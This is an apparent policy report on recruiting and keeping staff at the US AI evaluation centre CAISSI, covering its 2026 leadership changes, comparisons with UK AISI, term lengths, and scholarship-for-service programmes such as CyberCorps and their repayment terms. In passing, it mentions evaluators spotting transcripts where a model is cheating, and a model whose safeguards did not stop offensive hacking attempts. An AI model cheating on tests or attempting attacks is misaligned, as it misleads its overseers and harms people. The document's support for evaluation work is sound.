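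The promise of a job interview at Google or OpenAI is a sensible way to attract young engineers to most government software projects, but it would create a conflict of interest in an evaluation body that tests those companies. Tech Force was designed to modernise government technology in general, so supplying few evaluators would not make it a failure. But CAISSI could not simply copy it, because it would need to keep recruits away from work on any company that had nominated them or expected to interview them. There are so few frontier companies that this would leave some recruits with little to do.

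The cuts may also have made people less willing to apply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that applications for jobs at the Department of Veterans Affairs were down 50% so far in fiscal 2026 compared with the year before. Nursing differs greatly from AI research, and other factors affect those numbers, but anyone with a secure job elsewhere has reason to consider how the government treated its most recent hires.

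The UK started with a small team and a few well-known researchers. UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the taskforce and described it as a start-up inside government. It hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Leung is now its chief technology officer and also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

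Irving's recruitment illustrates how the start-up model worked in practice. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls asking what he would work on, since the institute already had people on evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. Most public bodies would have given him a job description. Senior researchers at frontier companies can also choose their own problems, within limits, so a government that cannot match the companies' pay must at least match that freedom.

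CAISSI also calls itself a start-up within government, but it has far fewer resources than UK AISI, which Transformer reports has more than three times as many staff. Transformer also reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. The comparison is rough, because companies choose what to publish and CAISSI may have passed on its findings privately. Even so, a researcher deciding where to apply can see only UK AISI's results.

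### CAISSI's leaders in 2026

Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday, 20 April 2026, and was out by Thursday. The Washington Post's anonymous sources said that the White House had forced him out over his time at Anthropic and that some senior White House officials had not known of his selection in advance, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

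The Commerce Department gave a different account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It had selected another director while Burns was still going through onboarding, and an official said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". This does not contradict the Post's account, since it gives no reason for the change. The Anthropic explanation seems likely, though it rests on unnamed officials.

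Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, which he held for four days. The White House could have raised any objection to his former employer before he gave up the stock. Future candidates from any company that falls out with an administration will want early assurance that their former employer won't disqualify them.

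Chris Fall succeeded Burns. He had a long record of managing public science and no ties to Anthropic. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). However, the department's April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, announced him as "the next Director" and did not mention a short stay. CyberScoop got no further explanation of his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in that job for less than a month, took over as acting head.

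While Fall was in charge, CAISI became less visible. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported. In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order directed several security agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities.

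There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this work secret, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) had a role, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible because other researchers learn from its findings. He also noted that CAISI had warned the public about security flaws in Chinese models.

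The ban on publishing was not total. In July, CAISSI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to Khanna (2026). In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why CAISSI had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and why it had lost two leaders. His letter describes both Burns and Fall as ousted, but the department says Fall resigned.

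Secrecy can also put off recruits. Many evaluators will spend only part of their careers in government, and a later employer would have to take their word for the quality of unpublished work.

CAISSI was short of money throughout. Its annual allocation of $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts CAISSI's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it also had half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The loan adds to CAISSI's funds but is a poor basis for permanent jobs.

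The reporting line changed next. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI six months earlier, around the time Burns left. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In early November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had lost other staff and still had no permanent director, although the Commerce Department had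 expected in July to name one within weeks.

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Its defenders say being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point about attention, because a testing body that nobody consults is hard to recruit for. Earlier in the year, CAISSI tested Anthropic's models shortly before the government restricted them, but Transformer found that its evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision.

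Informal reporting arrangements, though, can easily end. On 23 November, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton was set to take over the White House cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). One of the two offices that CAISSI's officials were due to report to had changed leaders within six weeks. A statute that fixed the centre's duties and reporting line would offer staff more security. The House bill on CAISSI would write its role into law, which Transformer suggests could help it attract talent.

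### Joining and leaving UK AISI

Irving gave two reasons for joining UK AISI in 2024. He thought technical progress on AI safety was too slow, so governments needed to know the risks and have the means to coordinate. He also thought technical work close to policy had an even worse shortage of senior people than the safety teams at AI companies. He consulted many people before deciding, and all but one thought UK AISI was the better choice. He was also uneasy about safety work at AI companies because it can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. He did not list pay as a reason for or against joining.

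Irving left in 2026, after rising to chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to research alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He calls UK AISI his favourite job to date and was to remain an adviser. Both essays end by inviting readers to apply, and people rarely criticise an employer in a recruitment pitch. The essays are therefore better evidence of what attracted Irving than of how the institute treats its staff in general.

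Still, some specifics in his account are useful. He says bureaucratic friction at the institute fell over time because teams that used their freedom to get results were given more of it. That process takes years and would be difficult to repeat in a body that changed its director every few months. His departure also suggests a limit to what any London employer can do about retention, since many of the field's best-paid jobs, and many of its people, are in the Bay Area. CAISSI's San Francisco office gives it an advantage over UK AISI there, if it gets the money to use it.

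UK AISI's leadership also changed. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, and the chief scientist left the following year. UK AISI still kept finding flaws in new models, and Irving describes several research teams that he had advised but that did not depend on him. An evaluation body can survive losing senior people if it has enough staff below them and its purpose stays the same, but CAISSI had neither advantage in 2026.

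### Short terms and long careers

One argument for short terms is that they widen the pool of candidates. In the four-year example, an engineer paid at CAISSI's special rate gave up $840,000 compared with working at a frontier company. A two-year term would cost her half as much, $420,000, if the company then rehired her on the same terms. More people can afford that, and more will try government work if they don't have to commit a whole career to it. But if she is counting on being rehired, she has a financial reason to keep the goodwill of a company whose models she may be testing, and the shorter her term, the sooner she will need that goodwill.

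Short terms should also bring in current skills. AI changes so quickly that someone who left a frontier company three years ago may not know how it now trains its models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has long given its programme managers terms of around three to five years, partly to bring in new ideas. But evaluators with good access keep learning on the job by testing each new generation of models and comparing several companies' systems.

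Recruits fresh from industry can also bring its habits of thought. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He changed his mind about which research independent bodies could do after two years outside, which is when a two-year term would have ended.

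To illustrate the effect of turnover, suppose an evaluation body has 40 technical posts, recruits need six months to become fully useful, and staff spend their last six months looking for their next job.

| | Two-year terms | Four-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| New recruits needed each year | 20 | 10 |
| Staff still learning the job | 10 | 5 |
| Staff looking for the next job | 10 | 5 |
| Staff in neither position | 20 | 30 |

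With two-year terms, half the staff are either learning or looking for work. The six-month figures are guesses. The table also assumes that everyone serves a full term and that the body fills each vacancy at once. If replacing someone took 100 days, about five of the 40 posts would be empty on average with two-year terms, compared with two or three with four-year terms. Some people would renew, which would reduce turnover, but others would leave early.

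A count of vacant posts understates what an evaluation team loses when experienced staff leave, because much of what a good evaluator knows is never written down, such as which companies answer questions fully the first time, or what a transcript looks like when a model is cheating. An experienced evaluator can also compare a company's current explanation with what it said about its last model. DARPA's managers mostly choose and oversee research projects, so they need this kind of memory less than evaluators who check the same few companies year after year.

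Permanent posts would not have prevented most of what happened to CAISSI. The end of a fixed term was not the reason Burns left, and the talent surge lost people in agencies that had promised some of them permanent jobs. Permanent staff still think about better-paid work elsewhere. They can leave whenever they like, and nobody knows beforehand that they are looking.

Nobody seems to have directly compared short and long terms in AI evaluation. A body that tests the same companies repeatedly probably needs permanent staff to look after its methods and its dealings with those companies, and specialists on terms closer to four years than two. Professors on loan from universities suit the specialist posts because they can return to jobs that don't depend on the companies they evaluate. Former staff can also stay on as advisers, as Irving did. His role is fairly easy to justify because he left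 to start a nonprofit, but it would be much harder to justify if he had gone back to DeepMind.

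## How scholarships for government service work

Scholarship-for-service programmes recruit people while they are still students, whereas the hiring routes described earlier draw on people who already have the skills. The government pays for a student's degree, and the student then works for the government for an agreed time, called the service obligation, or pays the money back. The closest American model for AI evaluation is CyberCorps, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run since 2001 to train cybersecurity staff. NSF has added AI to the programme and renamed it CyberAICorps, or CyberAI for short.

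### The contract, step by step

NSF makes grants to universities, which award the scholarships on merit, regardless of financial need. The current terms are in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*. Scholars must be US citizens or permanent residents, which excludes the many foreign students in American AI doctoral programmes. Scholars must also study full-time and show a commitment to a career in AI or cybersecurity. Undergraduates usually join for their last two years, and master's and doctoral students can also apply. A university that specialises in AI must teach its scholars at least four AI courses and two cybersecurity courses.

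The grant covers tuition and required fees. Undergraduates also receive a stipend of $27,000 a year and graduate students $37,000, from which they pay for housing and food. Each student gets another $6,000 a year for conferences, training, books and a laptop. Support lasts up to three years.

Scholars spend their summers in government internships, which the host agency pays for. An internship lets the agency see a scholar's work before it offers her a job.

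Federal jobs in this field typically require a high-level security clearance, so scholars agree to a background investigation. UMass Dartmouth's *UMassD Obligation Acknowledgement Form* requires a CyberCorps student to reimburse the government if she fails to qualify for government employment. A student could therefore finish her degree, fail the investigation and owe the whole scholarship.

A scholar also has to find her own internships and job, according to NSF's *FAQ*, though the programme office helps through job fairs, webinars and newsletters. Agencies can hire her and later make her permanent, both without a competition. The U.S. Code's *Federal Cyber Scholarship-for-Service Program* states that agencies "shall appoint" graduates this way, but in practice this makes scholars easier to hire and does not oblige any particular agency to hire one.

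Scholars must work for as long as they were funded, so two years of funding require two years of work. The programme office must approve the job in advance. At least 70% of scholars are supposed to go to federal executive agencies and at most 10% to teaching cybersecurity at participating universities. The remaining places, up to 20%, are in Congress, state, local and tribal governments, and a few nonprofits tied to those governments. A scholar has 18 months after her studies to start work and five years to complete her service, under the rule that NSF published in the Federal Register (2023). She must also document her employment every year and can become liable for repayment if she doesn't.

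A scholar who serves less than a year owes the full scholarship. After a year, she owes only the share for the time she didn't serve, so someone who completes one year of a two-year obligation owes half. Interest runs from the date of the award. If she doesn't pay at once, the government treats the debt like a federal student loan, with a six-month grace period. Before the 2023 rule, universities often could not arrange such loans because the debts exceeded federal borrowing limits, and many cases went to the Treasury for collection.

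NSF can extend the deadline for reasons such as further study, family or medical leave, or military service. It can cancel the obligation after death or permanent disability, or in cases of extreme hardship. As of November 2021, NSF had granted only 73 such waivers, full or partial, on the 4,709 scholarships awarded since 2001. Of the 49 full waivers it gave after graduation, 38 were for scholarships from the first three years.

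### Contracts that tie a student to one employer

The intelligence and defence programmes make similar bargains, but most of them promise the student a job.

| Programme | Amount per year | Years owed per year funded | Guaranteed job | Penalty for leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps, now CyberAI | Tuition, $27,000–$37,000 stipend and $6,000 allowance | 1 | No | All of it in the first year of service, then the unserved share; interest from the date of the award |
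| Stokes (National Security Agency) | Up to $30,000 for tuition and fees, plus a salary of about $36,000–$43,000 | 1.5 | Yes, at the NSA | Unserved share of tuition and fees, but not the salary |
| Pat Roberts (intelligence agencies) | Not fixed by law | Not fixed by law | Not promised by law | Not fixed by law |
| SMART (Defense Department) | Tuition, $30,000–$46,000 stipend and up to $3,500 in allowances | 1 | Yes, at the sponsoring facility | All funds, including stipends |

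The NSA recruits Stokes scholars in their last year of high school, and AI is one of the subjects they can study. According to the NSA's vacancy notice, they attend a college of their choice and work at the agency for at least 12 weeks each summer. After a four-year degree, a scholar owes the agency six years of work, so someone who starts at 18 would be about 28 before they could leave. In return, NSA's *Stokes Educational Scholarship Program* guarantees them a post. Scholars are paid employees while they study, so they must pass a background investigation and a polygraph interview before they start. A student who fails has no debt yet, which is fairer than the CyberCorps arrangement.

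The Pat Roberts Intelligence Scholars Program is the most flexible. Its statute lets the Director of National Intelligence set the terms and decide which skills the intelligence agencies lack. The programme can also reimburse people for study they have already completed.

The Department of Defense's SMART scholarship pays for one to five years of study. Each scholar has one sponsoring facility, such as a military laboratory, where she does her internships and her service, according to the SMART Scholarship Program's handbook. Scholarship America notes that the facility starts her security clearance process only after she receives the award. She signs the *Science, Mathematics, and Research for Transformation (SMART) Scholarship Service Agreement* (2023) before she knows her salary, which the facility sets when she graduates.

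The job that a scholarship guarantees may not suit the scholar. *Can I Appeal My SMART Scholarship Debt*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, describes scholars whose facility does not match their skills and who must work there or repay the scholarship if the programme refuses them a transfer. A firm that handles such disputes will mostly meet unhappy scholars, so the article is poor evidence of how common the problem is.

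Another Defense Department scholarship, the *Cyber Service Academy Scholarship Program* (2024), is less restrictive about where students work. It guarantees them a cybersecurity job somewhere in the department or the intelligence agencies. Like CyberCorps, it requires a year of service for each year of funding.

CAISSI could sponsor students as a SMART facility does. They would spend their summers helping test models and arrive after graduation knowing the methods. But the centre would have to promise jobs about two years ahead, and in September 2026 none of its teams was hiring. A promise from the whole Commerce Department would be safer for students, because they could work elsewhere in the department if CAISSI had no vacancy.

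### From an AI bill to CyberAI

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced the *AI Scholarship-for-Service Act* in the U.S. Senate in April 2021. Peters had introduced a version in 2020 that never reached a committee, according to FedScoop's *Senate bill looks to boost AI talent in government*. The 2021 bill copied most of its terms from CyberCorps. It would have required NSF to set up an AI scholarship and agencies to appoint the scholarship's graduates outside the competitive hiring system.

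Congress included a weaker version in section 10313 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The text on FindLaw allows but doesn't require NSF to create the programme, and says agencies "may" use the special appointment route. NSF first had to report on whether the programme was needed and feasible. But Congress added fellowships for master's and doctoral students, including in technology ethics, and ethics training for scholarship students.

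NSF's report followed in 2024 and estimated that at least 10,000 federal staff worked with AI or had AI skills. If that workforce grew by 17.6% over five years, federal agencies would need to hire roughly 400 to 600 recent graduates in 2028. If it doubled, they would need 1,200 to 1,900. NSF called both growth rates hypothetical, and the 2025 cuts make the higher one look especially doubtful.

NSF concluded that the government needed a scholarship to steer AI graduates into public jobs, that universities needed help to teach more AI students, and that graduate students needed fellowships. About half of federal AI openings were for new master's graduates and about a fifth were for new PhDs, but NSF expected too few of either to enter government. It thought agencies would need more experts in areas including "AI oversight and safety".

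There was less evidence that a scholarship would change students' choices. Five of 11 people interviewed at universities said it would be an important incentive, but universities stood to receive the money. NSF recommended building on CyberCorps, which already had rules and staff, and starting with the overlap between AI and cybersecurity before expanding to the rest of AI.

CyberAI follows that recommendation and covers both the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. Some of this training is close to AI evaluation, which includes testing models' hacking abilities and safeguards. The programme is less useful for people who plan to evaluate biological risks. Scholars can serve in the "AI or cybersecurity mission" of a government body, which should include CAISSI if the programme office agrees.

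NSF gave the first CyberAI awards, for fiscal year 2026, to 14 universities but did not announce a total. Each scholarship grant lasts three years and can be worth up to $2.5 million, so the 14 could cost up to $35 million. A university that received the maximum and supported only master's students, for two years each with tuition of $25,000 a year, could support about 15 after the $12,000 a year that NSF allows for each student's other costs. At that rate, the 14 universities could support roughly 210 students, about half the lower estimate of the graduates needed in 2028 alone. NSF plans to support up to 25 projects a year, and older CyberCorps grants continue, but only some of these scholars will want to test frontier models.

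### When repaying is worth more than serving

The service obligation binds a scholar financially only if leaving costs her more than she would gain. She gains by repaying when:

**Pay gap per year × years of service left > scholarship debt + interest**

After the first year of CyberCorps service, the time a scholar has left makes little difference to whether she gains financially by leaving. With half her service left, she owes half the scholarship, but she also has half as long to earn the higher salary. Ignoring interest, she gains by leaving if the annual pay gap exceeds one year's scholarship. During the first year, she owes the whole scholarship however long she has served, so leaving becomes steadily less attractive as the time left shrinks, until the debt drops at the first anniversary.

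A master's student with two years of CyberAI funding might receive $68,000 a year, made up of $25,000 for tuition plus a stipend and an allowance, for a total of $136,000. Simple interest is 8% a year, and each year's award is paid at the start of that year. She can earn $120,000 in a federal post, a little below CAISSI's lowest advertised salary, or $300,000, including shares, at a frontier company. The company figure is an assumption for a new graduate and is well below the median for engineers at AI companies.

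| When she leaves | Extra pay over the service left | Debt with interest | Gain from repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At graduation | $360,000 | $152,000 | $208,000 |
| After 11 months | $195,000 | $162,000 | $33,000 |
| After 12 months | $180,000 | $82,000 | $98,000 |
| After 18 months | $90,000 | $42,000 | $48,000 |

A scholarship recipient gains financially by leaving at any point, and gains most if she never serves. At graduation, repaying the scholarship is worthwhile if a company pays about $76,000 a year more than the government, which means an offer of only about $196,000. Staying for a twelfth month halves her debt, so even a reluctant scholar has good reason to complete a year.

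Tax makes leaving less attractive, because she pays tax on the extra salary but gets no tax relief on the repayment. If she keeps 65% of the extra pay, her gain from leaving at graduation falls to $82,000, and leaving after 11 months would make her about $36,000 worse off. A frontier company could make leaving more attractive again by covering her debt with a signing bonus.

The Stokes obligation is longer but cheaper to break for each unserved year. A scholar who received the maximum of $120,000 over four years owes six years of service, so each unserved year costs $20,000 plus interest. SMART's agreement, as worded, is stricter and requires a scholar in default to refund everything. A scholar who left six months early after a $136,000 award would have to earn $272,000 a year more elsewhere during those months to cover the refund, even before interest.

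Most CyberCorps scholars complete their required service. In its 2023 rule, NSF estimated that about 300 a year met their obligation through work and 18 owed repayment. Some of the 18 may have failed their courses or found no suitable job, so probably fewer than 18 left for better pay. But those figures come mainly from cybersecurity graduates, few of whom would have had a $300,000 job offer. The scholarship is fairly effective at keeping average graduates in government service, but not the AI graduates most in demand.

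NSF could ask Congress for a larger penalty, but scholars who wanted to serve and could not would also have to pay it. The federal hiring freeze of 2025 showed that many graduates can be kept from serving at once. A penalty large enough to compete with pay at frontier AI labs would be fair only if the government cleared students before they ran up a debt and then guaranteed them a job, as the NSA does.

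### Whether the model suits evaluation

Most evaluation bodies want people who already have experience, and CAISSI's February 2026 post did not accept a degree as a substitute. A student who begins a two-year master's in autumn 2027 will become available in 2029, when the models and the methods for testing them will have changed. She would be just becoming most useful when her service obligation ended two years later.

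New graduates can still run automated tests, build software and read transcripts, which frees senior staff for harder judgements. They also haven't worked for the companies they test. But they need experienced people to train them, so scholarships cannot make up for a shortage of senior staff.

Doctoral awards would bring in people with more research experience. CyberAI already accepts doctoral students, but it pays for at most three years, and NSF expects scholars to finish within the three-year grant. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so the scholarship suits students who are partway through. SMART's five years of funding would cover most of a doctorate.

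A bigger obstacle is that doctoral students in computer science usually receive free tuition and a stipend from their university without owing years of work in return. CyberAI's $37,000 may not be much more than they already get, and frontier companies would pay them more than master's graduates. A doctoral scholarship would need a larger stipend, or something else that students value, such as early access to unreleased models.

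Nonprofit evaluators could offer scholars more places to serve. The current laws count work at a nonprofit only if the nonprofit is affiliated with a state, local or tribal government and is part of critical infrastructure, which rules out METR. If METR qualified, graduates could serve there when CAISSI was not hiring. They would also have less reason to leave than at CAISSI, because METR pays far more.

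The main objection to counting work at private organisations as service is that taxpayers would be training staff for employers the government does not control. Federal student loan forgiveness already rewards work at many nonprofits, but an evaluation scholarship would need narrower limits because some nonprofits take money from AI companies. The programme office could approve employers that publish their findings and funding and meet a standard such as AEF-1. A for-profit evaluator like Apollo Research might do equally useful work, but jobs there would be harder to justify as public service.

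Scholarships for people later in their careers seem the best fit. SMART already funds "retention" scholars, full-time employees of a facility who take a degree and then return to work there. The Department of Defense's *DoD CySP 2024 KickOff* (2023) invited nominations of current employees for its cyber scholarship. The Stokes statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows the NSA to send existing staff for undergraduate or graduate training. A government biologist could spend a year studying machine learning and return to test whether models help people make biological weapons. She would bring years of experience in biology and might already have a clearance.

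Section 10313 would also admit AI professors on sabbatical, but CyberAI accepts only full-time students. A professor who spent a funded year learning to evaluate frontier models and then a year at CAISSI would need less supervision than a new graduate. Scholarships are less likely to attract experienced engineers from frontier companies, who need little extra training and would give up far more in pay than a year's tuition is worth.

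## The record of CyberCorps and the 2025 hiring freeze

For most of its history, CyberCorps seemed low-risk for students because nearly all graduates found qualifying work and few had to repay their scholarships. In 2025, the government stopped hiring many graduates but still held them to their contracts.

### What the programme has produced

NSF had awarded 6,146 scholarships by October 2025, and 5,341 of the recipients had graduated, according to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). The report gives a placement rate of 95.3%, with 4,724 graduates in qualifying jobs. That rate leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking, and including them lowers it to about 88%.

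Both rates are averages over the life of the programme, so two decades of good results hide much of the recent trouble. In every class that enrolled from 2003 to 2019, at least 92% of graduates found a qualifying job. The first two classes did worse, at 81% and 85%. NSF's yearly figures for the newest classes don't add up to its totals, so they don't reliably show when placement began to fail.

Of the graduates who started their first job between 2015 and October 2025, about 82% did so within six months of graduating.

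The NSA has hired 846 graduates, more than any other employer and about 18% of the total. The Defense Department as a whole, which includes the NSA, has taken 42%. Another 355 went to the nonprofit MITRE and 478 to the Energy Department's laboratories. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has hired only 72 in the programme's history.

NSF has released 97 scholars, or 1.6% of all recipients, from their obligations. Another 293 (4.8%) had to repay, including 123 who never graduated. Releases have become very rare. From 2018 to 2025, NSF granted seven full and 11 partial ones, and three more requests were pending.

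Much less is known about who stays after the obligation ends. OPM surveyed graduates who had completed their service between one and eight years earlier, and 440 answered. About 52% had stayed in their first job for at least three years. Scholarships last three years at most, so these people had stayed at least as long as they owed. The survey counted a promotion to a different post with the same employer as leaving, which makes retention look worse than it was. But people who have left government are probably less likely to answer. If about 300 scholars a year completed their service, as NSF once estimated, fewer than a fifth of those eligible replied. OPM didn't finish updating its own records system to collect this information until May 2025, too late for the report.

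Even perfect records would not show how many of these people the scholarship brought into government, because nobody has followed a comparison group. Some scholars would have taken a government job anyway. For *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, Crawford (2024) interviewed the staff who run the programme at 25 of the 135 participating universities. One suggested that some universities don't apply because their graduates will "probably be recruited into these kinds of jobs anyways". In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, some participants said they had always wanted to work in government, while others said they had not considered it until they saw a way to pay for their degree.

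The evidence on quality has the same problem. In OPM's evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates above other employees in similar posts. But universities choose scholars competitively, so the scholars were probably stronger than average before they joined the programme. A fairer test would compare students who narrowly won a scholarship with those who narrowly missed one, and follow both groups for ten years. Universities already rank their applicants, so NSF could run this study fairly cheaply.

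### From withdrawn offers to a backlog

President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025. Starting in February, NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Contract Management Agency withdrew job offers to CyberCorps scholars, according to Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes*. Other scholars lost internships or the mentors who had been preparing to hire them.

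Scholars still had 18 months from graduation to find a qualifying job. In July, the programme office advised them by email to "get creative" and look for more state and local jobs, though participants said those were scarce too. It also reminded them that working for a government contractor would not count. In August, universities learned that the annual January job fair, which had drawn 946 students in 2025, would not take place. Participants told CyberScoop that a replacement promised for October never happened, and that some agencies at a September fair had no jobs to fill. NSF stopped enrolling new scholars that autumn. It paid for 76 existing scholars to spend the summer on research at their own universities, which gave them experience but no contact with a future employer.

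One Indiana University student, who already owed more than $100,000 for an undergraduate degree, would owe another $150,000 if they found no job. More than 200 scholars organised to lobby agencies and Congress. The students who spoke to reporters were anonymous and probably angrier than most, but the cancelled offers are well documented because Defense One based its account on nearly a dozen of the emails.

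OPM responded in early November, during a government shutdown. It promised to work with NSF on a "mass deferment" once the shutdown ended and said it had not yet sent any scholars to repayment, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. The lack of repayments so far was limited reassurance, because many of the people affected by the freeze were still a long way from their deadlines. Someone who graduated in May 2025 had until November 2026 to find a job.

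In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and separate from CAISI, offered scholars 100 places. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025) describes them as internships, while MeriTalk's *CISA Opens 100 Cyber Roles for Students Through CyberCorps Program* says they also included jobs for graduates. NSF began enrolling new scholars again in January 2026.

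Then Congress failed to agree on funding for Homeland Security, and the department shut down on 14 February. At a virtual job fair that month, CISA told scholars that it could not hire anyone until it had a budget. In April, it cancelled the summer internships, and an official apologised to students for a second consecutive year of disruption (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026)). CISA continued to hire some graduates for critical posts. By the time the shutdown ended on 30 April, the agency had lost about 1,100 employees, according to MEAWW's *1,100 cyber guards gone as Mullin defends 'greatest mission'* (2026).

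In April, an OPM official said the agency was confident of placing nearly all eligible scholars "within the next couple months", according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. Slides from OPM's *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026) on 28 April listed more than 700 scholars seeking placement. On 2 June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 549 scholars were available to hire immediately. The two counts may not cover the same people, since the higher one could include students looking for internships, but either way OPM was far from placing nearly everyone.

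The June memo also suggests a cause. The 549 scholars were among 1,829 candidates whom OPM had already found qualified for technology jobs. The government therefore had plenty of qualified applicants, at least for ordinary technology jobs, and the bottleneck was in the agencies that were supposed to hire them.

The deferment is harder to trace. CyberScoop still described it as a plan in April 2026, although the shutdown it was meant to follow had ended in November 2025. The original deadline has now passed for scholars who graduated in May 2025, and there seems to be no public count of how many have received more time, found work or gone into repayment.

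Congress does not appear to have changed the repayment rules either. A House bill from January 2025 would pay for up to five years of study instead of three, according to LegiPlex's *Dale Strong Authored & Sponsored Legislation*. At the $68,000 a year used in the earlier example of a master's student, a student who received five years of funding and found no job would owe $340,000 before interest. Another bill, the Cyber PIVOTT Act, would create new scholarships at community colleges in return for two years of government service (TechTarget's *Cybersecurity workforce bill faces Trump's cuts, freezes*). That would send more graduates to the same government employers.

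### Who carried the risk

The contract made students bear the risk that the government would not hire them, because only they owed money if it didn't. NSF had paid for the degree and the university had received its grant, but no particular agency had promised to hire the graduate.

The penalty is reasonable for someone who takes a free degree and leaves for better pay, but it applies equally to a scholar who has sent out a hundred applications and found no agency hiring. In the earlier example, at 8% simple interest, a two-year scholarship worth $136,000 would have become a debt of about $169,000 by the end of the 18 months.

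Students are also badly placed to carry this risk. They cannot influence a hiring freeze or insure against one, and a freeze affects all of them at once, so they compete for the few jobs left. The government decides when to freeze hiring and can spread the cost over thousands of taxpayers for each student. It also has less reason to protect the programme from a freeze if the students bear the loss.

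AI graduates could repay such a debt more easily by joining a frontier company, but the government would then lose the people it wanted to recruit. The freeze can also hurt recruiting after it ends. Several participants told CyberScoop they would not have joined if they had known what would happen. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide whose boss supported CyberCorps, said of the students' lost trust, "I don't know how you get that trust back." Professors may also hesitate to recommend a scholarship that left their last students in debt.

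Signs of weakness appeared before the freeze. In January 2024, Crawford recommended that the government reduce uncertainty in hiring, start security clearances before graduation and give scholars a specific hiring preference. Those changes would have shortened the wait in a normal year, but a hiring preference does little to help scholars when an agency has no vacancies.

### Ways to protect students

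Some scholars suggested to CyberScoop that the government should offer a scholarship only if a job exists for the student to fill. Reserving jobs this way would address the problem most directly, and the NSA's Stokes programme already does it. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called on the administration to place existing scholars in federal jobs.

OPM has since moved in this direction. In July 2026, *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) told agencies to set aside posts and money for technology staff in fiscal 2027 and to identify which posts they planned to fill from the scholarship. Plans were due by 30 September. This is an improvement on asking students to be creative. But the plans cover one year at a time, agencies can amend them during the year, and the posts are reserved for scholars in general. A student who starts a two-year degree therefore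 still has no promise of a job at the end.

CyberCorps graduates from 2020 to 2025 earned about $85,000 a year on average, so reserving jobs for 300 graduates would commit agencies to roughly $25 million a year in salaries. The agencies would get work for that money, but the loss of flexibility would be harder for them, because each would have to keep a post open for someone it chose two years earlier, even if its needs had changed. Reserved posts would also depend on funding. CISA had publicly promised its internships but could not fill them when its department's money ran out.

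Scholars also asked the government to waive repayment for anyone who could not find a job. Walkinshaw suggested "extensions or exceptions". If the government had waived repayment for all 549 scholars on OPM's June list, and each had received $136,000, it would have given up claims to about $75 million before interest, slightly more than the programme's $72 million budget for fiscal 2025. The true cost would be lower, because the government had already spent the money and would not have recovered all of it, and many of the 549 may yet find jobs.

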